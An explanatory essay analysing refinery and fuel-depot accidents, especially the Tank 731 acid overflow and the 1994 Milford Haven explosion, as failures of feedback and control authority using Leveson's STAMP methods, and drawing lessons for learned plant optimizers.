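# Refinery and fuel depot accidents with false readings and unclear control authority, and what they imply for learned plant optimizers

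## How a plant is controlled and how accidents are read as control failures

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots keep flammable liquids and gases in closed vessels and pipes, where nobody can see them. People and computers can monitor such a plant only through instruments and control it only through valves, pumps and heaters. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, the Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Buncefield fuel depot in England later that year, liquid kept flowing into vessels that could not hold it. Operators were working from false or missing readings, and it was unclear who could or should stop the flow.

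Some companies now add a learned optimizer above a plant's ordinary controls. This software is trained on plant data or in simulation, and it sets targets for the ordinary controllers to pursue a goal such as higher throughput or lower energy use. It could repeat the flaws behind those accidents, make them worse or remove some of them, depending on what it can command and what information it uses.

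### One vessel

Suppose liquid runs into the top of a 100-cubic-metre vessel, and a pump draws it from the bottom and pushes it through an outlet valve. A sensor on the side measures the level. To keep the vessel half full, an operator gives a controller a setpoint, or target value, of 50 per cent. *Process Controls*, a US Department of Energy training handbook for nuclear facilities, divides the controller's work into measurement, comparison, computation and correction. If the sensor reads 60 per cent, the controller subtracts the setpoint to get an error of 10 points, computes how much further to open the outlet valve and sends the valve a signal. As the level falls, the reading falls too, and the correction shrinks. The sensor, controller and valve form a control loop, and the reading that returns to the controller is called feedback.

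Most controllers at this level apply some version of one rule, which for this vessel comes to:

valve signal = base signal + K × (error + running total of the error ÷ T)

An engineer tunes the constants K and T. The first term in the bracket responds to the present error. The running total (the "integral" term) keeps growing as long as any error lasts, so it removes small offsets that the first term would leave.

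This rule calculates the error as the reading minus the setpoint, so it doesn't use the actual level. Suppose 60 cubic metres an hour flow in and out, the sensor sticks at the setpoint of 50 per cent, and the inflow then rises to 80. The controller computes an error of zero and leaves the valve alone. The vessel gains 20 cubic metres an hour, and its empty half fills in two and a half hours. A sensor stuck at 48 per cent is worse, because the reading is then always slightly below the setpoint. The running total of the error keeps growing, and the controller steadily closes the outlet valve while the vessel fills.

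A mass balance provides an independent check, because what enters a vessel must equal what leaves it plus what accumulates. Flow meters on both pipes would show 20 cubic metres an hour more entering than leaving, even if the level reading stayed steady. The simple loop does not make this comparison, so a person or another piece of software has to.

All of this describes automatic mode. In manual mode the operator sets the valve signal directly, the setpoint has no effect, and the level rises or falls with the difference between the two flows. Operators need this option because, as the Department of Energy handbook insists, they must be able to take over when automatic control fails. But a loop shown on the plant's drawings may be in manual on a given day, providing no automatic control. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) treats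 advanced loops left in manual as a routine part of operation.

The controller's output meter shows the signal sent to the valve, so it may read 70 per cent open when the valve has jammed at 10 per cent. Many valves have a positioner, a device that compares the demanded position with the actual one and adjusts the air pressure driving the valve until they agree. A positioner corrects small discrepancies but cannot free a jammed valve, and operators in the control room can tell that the valve has jammed only if the plant has a separate position signal or a flow meter downstream.

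The best-known case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it had closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the staff did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a position indicator as one of the root causes, because a "command to close" signal does not adequately show that a valve has closed. The commission's post-accident plan, as summarised in *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, called for reactor control rooms to have position indication for such valves.

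Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) generalises the point in its guidance on control systems, which advises measuring the thing that matters as directly as possible. To check that a stirrer is working, it recommends measuring the torque on the shaft, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns at the right speed. To check that cooling water is reaching a reactor, it recommends measuring the flow rather than whether the pump has stopped.

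### The layers above it

A refinery has many such loops, and a distributed control system (DCS) runs them and shows their readings and alarms to the operators. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes cascades, in which a slower outer loop determines the setpoint of a faster inner one. For example, instead of moving the valve itself, the vessel's level controller might give a flow controller a setpoint of 65 cubic metres an hour, and the flow controller would adjust the valve to reach it.

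*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a control hierarchy ordered by speed. At the top, an optimizer makes economic decisions about setpoints every few hours or days. Below it, a supervisory controller calculates how to reach those setpoints, usually by using a mathematical model to predict the plant's response. The ordinary loops at the bottom act within seconds. One piece of software may do both upper jobs, so "supervisory optimizer" here means anything above the loops that writes their setpoints.

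Such an optimizer can affect safety without directly moving a valve. Suppose it calculates that the plant earns more with the vessel 70 per cent full, and raises the level setpoint from the operator's 50 per cent to 70. The spare volume shrinks from 50 cubic metres to 30. With the same imbalance of 20 cubic metres an hour, the time between the sensor sticking and the vessel overflowing drops from two and a half hours to an hour and a half.

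The safety instrumented system is separate from this hierarchy and has its own sensors, logic and valves, which shut equipment down when a limit is passed. On the vessel it might be a second level sensor near the top, wired to a valve that closes the inlet. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip, and its value depends on its independence. HSE allows designers to claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one in eleven years. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. If the operator fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred, all three fail together, causing an overflow, roughly once in 11,000 years. Multiplying the figures this way is valid only if the failures are independent. If the controller, the operator's screen and the trip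 all depend on one level sensor, a fault in that sensor can make all three safeguards fail, and the estimated overflow rate rises towards the sensor's failure rate.

Simulations can hide a trip's dependence on its sensor. The model plant in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* shuts down when reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals, when reactor temperature exceeds 175 °C, or when the true volume of liquid in any of three vessels leaves its limits. The true volume is available in the simulator, but a trip in a real plant has to rely on a sensor reading.

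Designers usually keep optimizers away from the safety system. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, and placed agents built on language models above the loops that could not bypass the protection. That restriction is sensible, but an optimizer that runs the plant closer to its limits can still change how often the plant needs the safety system, without sending that system a command. HSE wants ordinary control systems designed so that their failures do not call on the protective system more often than its designers anticipated.

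Operators handle situations between normal control and shutdown. When a pump fails or a condenser fouls, Vyas and Mercangöz point out, neither the control loops nor the safety system necessarily determines the best response. An operator has to interpret the alarms, find the likely cause and act before the safety system trips. Managers influence the plant indirectly, by deciding how many operators are on shift, which repairs can wait, what training people get and how hard the plant runs.

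### What "learned" adds

An engineer who builds a conventional optimizer writes down equations for the plant and a goal, and the software searches for the setpoints that serve the goal best. In a learned optimizer, some or all of this is fitted to data instead. The result may be a model, which predicts how the plant will respond, or a policy, which maps readings straight to actions. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The software tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents this as a way to get control rules without an explicit model of the plant, and notes that many designs keep the ordinary controller and only tune or augment it. A fitted policy doesn't list its assumptions. In a written model, an engineer can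 find the line that makes outflow depend on valve position and ask what happens if the valve jams. A fitted policy may depend just as heavily on that relation, because it held in every hour of the training data, but no line states it. The plant can also change after training. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, names models that drift over time among the significant risks, along with bypasses of safety processes. HSE's guidance, written while parts of the international standard on safety electronics were still in draft, already classed learning systems in direct control of a process as "novel" and asked for an adequate assessment of their risks.

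### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures that starts when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake, and that a barrier could have stopped. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed an alternative model called STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and restates it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). STAMP treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on how a system behaves. For the vessel, the constraint is that the level must never reach the top. An accident means that the controls did not enforce the constraint, whether or not any component broke.

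STAMP describes people, software and organisations in the same terms, as controllers. Each controller issues commands based on a process model, which is its representation of the plant's state. An operator holds this model in mind, while software may store it as a few variables, and feedback updates it. Each controller also has a responsibility (what it must ensure), authority (the commands it can give) and accountability (how others learn whether it did its job). Together, the controllers form the plant's control structure, in which commands run down and feedback runs up. Responsibility and authority may belong to different controllers, as when an operator is responsible for a tank's level but another company runs the pump that fills it.

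Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in advance with this model, go round the loop and list what can go wrong at each point. Applied to the vessel, the main entries look like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| False feedback | The level sensor sticks at 50 per cent while the vessel fills |
| Missing feedback | No instrument measures the flow in the outlet pipe |
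| Late feedback | The level reading reaches the screen after the time to act has passed |
| Wrong process model | The reading is right, but the operator takes the rise for a normal start-up surge |
| Command not carried out | The controller signals the outlet valve to open and the valve stays shut |
| Conflicting controllers | The optimizer raises the inflow while the operator is trying to empty the vessel |

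One of these faults can cause another. Leveson and Thomas single out control rules that assume an earlier command worked, which is most dangerous when no feedback would show that it hadn't. If the command was never carried out, the controller's process model is wrong, and the controller bases its next command on that model. An accurate sensor can also mislead. For example, a locked aircraft wheel correctly registers zero speed while the aircraft slides down the runway.

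The explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 shows why Leveson thinks a search for broken parts is not enough. Operators were restarting a unit after a catalyst change and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. When liquid in a separation vessel rose past its maximum level, the protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators had no display of how fast the reactor's temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought it was starting too slowly. The reactor burst even though the protection system had worked as designed. Designers and operators had ruled out a reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst on the basis of earlier tests, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. Written assumptions can therefore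 also become outdated, though people can look them up and test them again.

It is uncertain how much better this approach is than the established ones. The process industry mostly relies on HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team works through deviations such as "no flow" at each part of a plant. Leveson reports one careful comparison, at a fertilizer plant, where an expert HAZOP team generated 436 actions but missed the flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A smaller team using STPA, the method in the handbook, anticipated the flaw without knowing of the incident. But the comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson, who invented STPA, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in this industry are only beginning. With hindsight, almost any accident can be redrawn as a faulty control loop, so a neat diagram by itself is weak evidence for the approach. Leveson also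 predicts, in one sentence and without evidence, that AI in process control will make it even harder for operators to supervise automation.

The vocabulary is still useful because it distinguishes things that accident accounts tend to run together. By Leveson's account, level sensors and alarms at Texas City were out of order, the control board did not give operators accurate information, and responsibility and authority were diffuse. Operators needed both an accurate reading of the level in the tower and a clear understanding of who had to act, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. An analysis of each accident should therefore establish what was true in the plant, what the instruments showed, who could act, and who believed that they should.

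## An acid tank overflow in 2008, analysed step by step

On 7 August 2008 a tank of sulphuric acid overflowed at a refinery. The spilled acid gave off sulphur dioxide, and workers nearby reported burning in their eyes, noses, throats and lungs. Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas, in *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, used this small accident to demonstrate how to analyse a loss as a failure of control. The procedure is now known as CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory).

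CAST begins with the events. The analyst then draws the plant's control structure and examines it from the bottom up, from the pipes and instruments to the operators, the maintenance department and the managers. For each controller, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, the circumstances, and any false beliefs about the plant that could explain its actions. The analyst then looks for poor coordination between controllers and for gradual changes in how the plant runs, and finally makes recommendations. Throughout, the analyst assumes that most people mean well, and asks why their actions made sense to them at the time.

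### The morning of the overflow

The unit burned waste gas containing hydrogen sulphide, which produced sulphur dioxide, and cooled the hot gas with dilute sulphuric acid. A small stream of that acid went to Tank 731. The tank held the acid long enough for dissolved sulphur dioxide to escape through a vent to another tower for treatment. When the tank overfilled, the acid reached the ground with much of the sulphur dioxide still in it.

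At 08:33 the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, signalled a control valve to open and let acid into the tank. The flow meter showed no flow. The board operator asked the outside operator, who worked among the equipment, to check whether the hand-operated block valves around the control valve were shut. At 09:11 the outside operator found them open. The two tried different control valve settings, and the outside operator opened and closed the block valves in case something was stuck. At about this time the tank level, then 7.2 feet (2.2 metres), began to rise.

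The outside operator heard a clunk and thought something might have come loose, so at 09:25 the board operator opened the control valve again for about two minutes. The meter still showed no flow. By then the level had reached about 7.7 feet. The board operator signalled the valve to close, and the outside operator left for another job with the block valves still open.

A high-level alarm sounded at 09:37, when the level was about 8.5 feet. The board operator acknowledged it and disabled it a minute and a half later. At 09:49 an alarm on another unit distracted him, and a minute later the tank overflowed. The sulphur dioxide alarm sounded at 10:00, when the reading was 4 parts per million, and the reading soon reached 25, the instrument's maximum. An emergency alarm sounded on the other unit at about the same time, and the board operator sent the outside operator there. The outside operator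 closed the block valves at Tank 731 at about 10:31. A supervisor sounded the evacuation alarm at 10:54, nearly an hour after the gas alarm.

### What the board operator believed

Leveson and colleagues reconstruct the board operator's process model at several moments. Three of them show how far it had drifted from the state of the tank:

| Time | What the board operator believed | What was true |
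|---|---|---|
| 09:25 | The valve is closed, nothing is flowing and the level is 7.2 feet | Acid had been flowing in, and the level was about 7.7 feet |
| 09:37 | The level is still 7.2 feet and the alarm is false | The level was about 8.5 feet and rising |
| 10:00 | This is another minor gas release | The tank had been overflowing for ten minutes |

The first error came from the flow meter, which was broken and showed no flow regardless of the valve's position. Both operators relied on it, so the second operator's reading added no independent evidence. The outside operator tried to confirm by eye that nothing was flowing, but did not repeat the check after the clunk, when it would have mattered most.

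The tank also had two level transmitters, which gave different readings. One had been erratic since January 2006, and its alarm, set at 7.5 feet, did not sound when the acid rose past that level. The other transmitter worked and triggered the alarm at 8.5 feet. The board operator did not know that the lower alarm was out of order, so its silence seemed to confirm that the level was below 7.5 feet. When the upper alarm sounded, he thought the liquid was "tickling" the sensor.

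The valve had no position sensor, so the control room could see only that the signal to close had been sent. The same problem misled the staff at Three Mile Island. In its own report, the refinery took the process data as confirmation that the valve was closed, but those data could record only the command. Leveson and colleagues think the valve may have stuck open, and the tank levels fit that explanation. The tank gained about half a foot in the 14 minutes before 09:25 and 0.8 feet in the 12 minutes after it, so the command to close did not slow the filling.

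The refinery's report concluded that the evidence "should have been sufficient" to show the board operator that the tank was filling. Leveson and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the investigators, unlike the operator, knew which reading would turn out to matter. Most of the information he had at the time suggested that the tank was not filling.

Leveson and colleagues may defend the operator too strongly. He could have called up a graph of the tank level on his control board. They conclude that he had little reason to, since the board did not show it by default. But suspecting a false alarm is a reason to check the level, and he could have done this without going outside. The "tickling" explanation is also odd, because it fits the alarm at 7.5 feet, only 0.3 feet above the tank's normal level, better than the alarm that sounded, which was 1.3 feet above what he believed the level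 to be. He may not have known which of the two alarms he was hearing. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether he looked at the working level indicator, and they call for a full study of the control room's displays.

### Maintenance and management

The erratic transmitter went two and a half years without a work order, until July 2008. Maintenance staff supposedly repaired it on 25 July, but two weeks later it was faulty again. The refinery's target for the average age of safety-related work orders was 28 days or less, but the actual average was 86. The maintenance manager knew about the backlog and was trying to reduce it, but some records listed finished jobs as open, and others marked routine jobs as safety work. Managers relied on those records to know the condition of the plant, so they too had inaccurate information.

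Nobody had written a procedure for moving acid into the tank, so no document stated the level at which the tank counted as full. In its HAZOP, the refinery had not identified any critical alarm for this operation. Someone at the refinery suggested to the analysts that this was because the transfer was an infrequent batch job.

The evacuation was late partly because of how the company had divided authority. Company policy left it to any employee to assess the situation and decide what level of evacuation was necessary. The outside operator believed he had the authority to evacuate the unit but was unsure whether conditions were bad enough. Gas alarms went off about once a month, usually for minor reasons, and no procedure stated what concentration required an evacuation. The gas alarm also triggered only flashing lights, and several of the exposed workers were more than 100 yards away and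 could not see them.

The refinery's report recommended reinforcing this policy, which allows everyone to sound an alarm but requires nobody to. Leveson and colleagues recommend rewriting it because each person is likely to wait for someone else. They suggest making one person responsible, with backups, and specifying when to sound the alarm. They also argue that people under stress tend to diagnose a problem before calling for help, and that asking employees to assess the situation encourages this delay.

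The two sets of recommendations differ in the same way on alarms. The first of the refinery's eight recommendations is to reinforce operators' duty to respond to alarms. But the board operator ignored the level alarm because he thought it was false, and a reminder of his duty would not have changed that belief. One of the 25 recommendations from Leveson and colleagues addresses the belief directly, by adding an alarm that sounds if the level rises while the inlet valve is supposed to be closed. The control system already had the command to close and the reading from the working transmitter. At the rate the tank was filling, an alarm triggered by a rise of 0.3 feet would have sounded at about 09:30, some 20 minutes before the overflow. A little more automation would probably have helped here, without any machine learning.

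The longer list also has a weakness, which is that its 25 items are unranked. Many are instructions to the refinery to review, evaluate or investigate something, and a manager with a maintenance backlog might not know which to do first.

### How far to trust the analysis

The analysts worked from the refinery's accident report, the answers to a few questions and their general knowledge of the industry, without investigating the refinery themselves. They captioned their diagram of the control structure "almost surely incorrect", but they argue that misassigning a responsibility has little effect on the result, because somebody ought to hold it and the purpose is to find weaknesses, not to assign blame.

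This reply is convincing for the evacuation policy, because the gap existed whichever department was supposed to close it. It is much less convincing about why managers tolerated broken equipment, which depends on what particular people knew. The analysis lists the beliefs of maintenance and operations managers as unknown, and describes those of plant and corporate managers as "probably lots of wrong information". Leveson and colleagues say they had little information about the levels above the operators because the refinery's report concentrated on the operators. CAST's main advantage is supposed to be that it explains those higher levels, but at this refinery it mostly produced questions about them.

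Hindsight can also affect which missing controls the analysts list, and CAST does not guard against this. Reconstructing the operator's beliefs makes it harder to judge him by the outcome, but the analysts still knew the outcome when they chose the controls. The alarm for a rising level with a closed valve is an obvious choice only after a tank has overflowed in that way.

Two analysts might also reach different conclusions about the same accident. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four existing analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two that used STAMP shared 65 per cent of their causal factors, while the two that used Accimap, which maps causes across the levels of an organisation, shared 38 per cent. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent, so the choice of method largely determined which causes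 an analyst found.

A larger test gave a less favourable result. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), safety practitioners analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. They were given a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributory factors, and had only to place each factor in the structure and classify the failure. The researchers compared the results of ten analysts with one another and found a median agreement of 57 per cent. The two rival methods each reached 42 per cent, and the target was 80. When 30 participants repeated the exercise after four weeks, they matched on average only 54 per cent of their own earlier choices.

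These participants were mostly new to CAST and had an hour for each analysis, so experienced investigators might do better. But the researchers had spared them the hardest steps, finding the factors and drawing the structure, where Leveson and colleagues had to guess. Consistent answers could also still be wrong. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared analyses made with CAST and two other methods against an expert's, and found that none of the three reached a satisfactory standard.

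How analysts classify a cause in CAST can affect the remedy they recommend. If one analyst blames the 09:37 decision on the operator's training and another blames the display, their analyses will lead the refinery to spend money on different things. Classification matters less for the broken flow meter, which two analysts may file under different headings and still both recommend fixing. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling several analyses collects the false findings along with the true ones, so pooling is not a reliable solution.

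### Finding the flaw in advance

STPA uses the same kind of control structure before anything has gone wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises the procedure. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out scenarios that could lead to each one. A control action can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it when doing so is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

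For Tank 731, the last of these would include letting acid flow in for too long. The team would then ask how that could happen, and one answer is that the operator orders the valve to close, but it stays open and no instrument shows this. The method can therefore produce the right scenario, but it is harder to say whether a team working in 2007 would have picked it out from all the others. Finding out would require testing the method on a plant whose flaws the team does not know.

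The fertilizer plant comparison by Jamal and others (2022), which Leveson reports, comes closest to such a test. The system removed carbon dioxide from process gas and had both automatic and human controls. The HAZOP team studied it before start-up, and independent reviewers checked the results. Most of the team's 436 actions concerned things like interlocks, alarms and procedures. Before the hydrogen fire, the team had not identified the need to close a seal gas supply valve when the methanator, another part of the plant, tripped.

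The STPA team worked only from information available before start-up. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, though it could ask questions as they arose. Leveson gives no head counts. Each team included people with more than a decade of experience in its method.

Both methods identified physical problems such as blocked valves, but only STPA identified the corrections that the plant made after the fire. The researchers also found that HAZOP had not adequately covered missing or unsafe logic in automatic controllers, missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, or shared causes that could disable supposedly independent safeguards. Several of these gaps would matter for any software that writes setpoints for a plant's ordinary control loops.

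The design favoured STPA in one respect, because the plant had already had an incident that its HAZOP missed. A fair comparison would also include plants where HAZOP caught a serious flaw, to see how often STPA would have missed it. Leveson also does not report how many recommendations STPA produced, so it is hard to judge how much unnecessary work came with the useful finding.

The study was probably not independent of STPA's developers either. Its author list is scrambled in Leveson's references, but it includes "John" and "Thomas, P.", which suggests that John Thomas was an author. He co-wrote the Tank 731 analysis and the *STPA Handbook*, and he developed the method further in his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. His involvement doesn't invalidate the result, since the STPA team did not know about the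 fire, but it makes it more valuable for outsiders to repeat the study.

That repetition is still lacking. Leveson wrote in April 2026 that many of the few other published comparisons pit expert HAZOP teams against STPA beginners, often on very simple systems. STPA now appears in more engineering standards, including SAE J3307, which SAE International published in 2025. This adoption suggests that engineers find the method usable, but it cannot show how many refinery flaws STPA would catch that HAZOP would miss.

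## Milford Haven, 1994: a valve shown open that was shut

At Milford Haven, fourteen years before the Tank 731 incident, a valve stayed shut while its control signal was set to fully open. The reverse probably happened at Tank 731, where a valve stayed open after the board operator had signalled it to close. The Milford Haven plant was much larger, and the mistake there ended in an explosion.

The unit was a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into the lighter hydrocarbons used in fuels. It belonged to the Pembroke Cracking Company and stood inside Texaco's refinery, across the water from the town of Milford Haven. HSE investigated the accident and published a full report in 1997. HSE's short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, begins with a lightning storm and gives the direct cause as failures of management, equipment and control systems during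 the hours that followed.

### From the storm to the explosion

The storm passed over the refinery between 7.20 and 9.00 on the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which keeps a database of industrial accidents set off by natural hazards, records a 0.4-second power loss followed by a series of dips. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly. Safety valves on the crude distillation column lifted, lightning ignited the vapour they released, and the staff shut the crude unit down. By the end of the morning they had also shut down all the cracking company's units except the cracker.

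The cracker lost its feed of heavy oil at 7.47 and had regained it by 8.00. Two more power interruptions, at 8.27 and 8.29, made the upset worse. During this disturbance one valve closed and did not reopen, but liquid kept flowing into the vessel behind it. Once that vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns waste gas.

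A flare can burn gas safely but not slugs of liquid, so each unit had a knock-out drum, a vessel that caught the liquid before the gas went on to the stack. The cracker's main gas compressor had shut down, so the unit's drum was also receiving the gas the compressor normally handled. Operators were still trying to restart the compressor when the drum overfilled. Liquid surged into an outlet pipe built for vapour, and the pipe broke at a corroded elbow. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped as a mixture of liquid and vapour. Some 30 seconds later, at 13.23, the cloud reached a heater about 110 metres away and exploded.

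Twenty-six people were hurt, none of them seriously. The toll was low mainly because few people work at a refinery on a Sunday. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn until the fuel ran out on Tuesday evening. Power interruptions had knocked out the air conditioning controls, so the control room door was open and the blast damaged the inside. The neighbouring alkylation unit, which contained highly toxic hydrogen fluoride, withstood the explosion. According to the Joint Research Centre, Britain lost about a tenth of its refining capacity for four and a half months.

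More than five hours passed between the first loss of feed and the explosion, a long time for a vessel to keep filling unnoticed. The operator at Tank 731 had about 25 minutes, so the two accidents pose different problems.

### Three vessels and valve FV-436

Three columns in series separated the cracker's lighter products. The deethaniser removed the very light gases. The remaining liquid flowed to the debutaniser, where heating drove off propane and butane. The rest, called naphtha, flowed to the naphtha splitter, which divided it into a lighter and a heavier part. Valve FV-436 controlled the flow from the debutaniser to the splitter.

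When feed to such a series stops, the levels fall, and each level controller closes its outlet valve to keep some liquid in its vessel. When the feed returns, the levels rise and the valves should open again in turn. FV-436, the debutaniser's outlet valve, stayed shut, so liquid flowed into the debutaniser but could not leave.

According to the investigation report, the control room had four pieces of information about whether valve FV-436 was open. The signal to the valve stood at 100 per cent open, and a flow meter near it showed flow. The debutaniser's level gauge stood at 79 per cent, while the splitter, the next vessel along, read empty for more than four hours.

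The first three were all misleading. Together they gave a reassuring picture of a vessel that was rather full but steady, with its outlet wide open and liquid leaving. The valve signal, as at Tank 731, recorded only the command, not the valve's position. Later accounts tend to blur this distinction. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, a one-page analysis for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, writes that the control system indicated that the valve was open. Lawler (2017), in *PSM is not decreasing the number of Loss Events*, pairs the case with Three Mile Island as wrong information from a normally reliable source. The pairing is apt in that the Three Mile Island valve had the opposite fault, appearing closed when it was open. But the Milford Haven signal was not a normally reliable source for the valve's position, because it never measured it.

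The 100 per cent figure could even have served as a warning. When the signal stays at its limit and the level does not fall, the controller can do no more to lower it. Either too much liquid is coming in or too little is getting out.

The fourth reading was the true one, and nothing was reaching the splitter. Combining it with the others required a mass balance, which the false flow reading made harder. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 cubic metres an hour were entering the debutaniser and that the meter near FV-436 also read 60. A balance around the debutaniser alone would look correct, with 60 in, 60 out and a steady level. The error would appear only in a balance that included the splitter, which was empty although the meter implied that 240 cubic metres had entered it in four hours.

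Even then, an empty splitter would not have been conclusive, because liquid might have been leaving it as fast as it arrived. An operator would also have had to check the flow of naphtha out of the splitter, which must have fallen to zero with no supply. The inference therefore needed at least three readings from two vessels and some arithmetic. A trained operator could easily have managed this with 15 uninterrupted minutes.

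### Why nobody made the inference

The control system's screens showed individual parts of the unit, but none gave an overview of the whole process or compared what went into it with what came out. Operators had to think for themselves of comparing the splitter's level with the debutaniser's flows. Among the lessons of the HSE investigation, the Joint Research Centre lists overview displays with mass and volume balances where appropriate, and training in simple balance checks for staff who run into problems with flows and levels.

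A British refinery could build a process overview display four years before the accident, so the technology was not the obstacle. In 1990, engineers at Conoco's Humber refinery in England finished installing new controls on a cracker, with about 100 custom displays. *FCCU Advanced Controls Increase Feed Rate and Column Stability*, by Rowlands, Konuk and Kleinschrodt, describes overview screens there that used colour and blinking to give operators a bird's-eye view. The screens showed the status of the control strategies, not the balance of material, so they might not have exposed a stuck valve either. It is fair to say in the designers' defence that the craft of designing such displays was still new. In the podcast discussion *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* (Purdum and Kerin, 2024), Trish Kerin of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre doubts that the industry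 then understood graphic displays as it does now.

Alarms took up the operators' attention. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion the control system produced 275 of them, or one every 2.3 seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, notes that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on them all. If they shared the work equally, each had less than five seconds per alarm. (British guidance that the accident helped to prompt, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), aims at fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.)

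Alarm priorities gave the operators little help in choosing what to deal with, because 87 per cent of the 2,040 alarms in the system, about 1,775, ranked as high priority. Many of these only gave information and called for no action. If the final 275 alarms came in the same proportions, some 240 were high priority, and an operator who ignored all the others would still have faced one every 2.7 seconds. Kerin attributes this to early computer control systems, which made it so easy to add alarms that engineers put them on almost everything. Wiring a new alarm into an older panel took work and space, which had kept the numbers down.

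The alarm count for the last minutes is the most quoted figure from the accident, but FV-436 had already been shut for hours by then. Those final alarms may well explain why nobody acted on the rising level in the flare drum, but they cannot explain why nobody had found the shut valve by eleven o'clock. The alarm rate earlier in the morning matters more for that question, though the evidence for it is weaker. Human Factors 101 gives an estimate of more than one alarm every two to three seconds for several hours, and HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage lasting five hours. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the operators never had a quiet quarter of an hour in which to find the valve.

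Poor maintenance made the true reading harder to believe. After the accident, investigators tested 39 instrument loops and found that 24 (62 per cent) needed attention. The Joint Research Centre describes the tests as covering instruments whose faulty behaviour had contributed to the accident, so the percentage applies to the instruments the operators most needed that morning, not to the whole refinery. Where gauges are often wrong, an operator who sees one reading disagree with several others has good reason to blame the gauge. Three readings indicated that naphtha was flowing and one correctly indicated that it wasn't, so the sensible habit of trusting the majority gave the wrong answer.

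The four readings are easier to interpret listed together here than they were on the day of the accident, when they were scattered among hundreds of others and nobody knew to compare these four. The designers and managers have less excuse, because they had years to ask what an operator would need to see if a valve stuck.

### The flare drum and its pump

Relief valves and a flare protect a plant when operators fail to diagnose a fault. The relief valves protected the debutaniser by releasing the excess into the knock-out drum. Whether the drum overfilled then depended on how quickly its pumps could empty it.

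Until 1991, when the drum filled, an automatic system pumped the liquid at about 221 cubic metres an hour to the refinery's slops tanks, which hold waste oil for reprocessing. That year the company changed the system to return the liquid to the cracker's recovery section at 7 to 9 cubic metres an hour. According to Marsh, the company wanted to lose less hydrocarbon and spend less on reprocessing. The drum collects little liquid in normal operation, so the smaller flow was enough and the change saved money. The Joint Research Centre found no recorded safety assessment of the change.

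The change cut the automatic rate by a factor of 25 or more. On the day of the accident the drum took in two large quantities of liquid, and the figures can be set against both pumping rates:

| | First filling | Second filling |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 44 m³ in 14 minutes | 60.5 m³ in 10 minutes |
| Average rate of filling | 189 m³ an hour | 363 m³ an hour |
| Old system could remove meanwhile | 52 m³ | 37 m³ |
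| New system could remove meanwhile | about 2 m³ | about 1.5 m³ |
| Time for old system to clear it afterwards | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time for new system to clear it afterwards | 4.9 to 6.3 hours | 6.7 to 8.6 hours |

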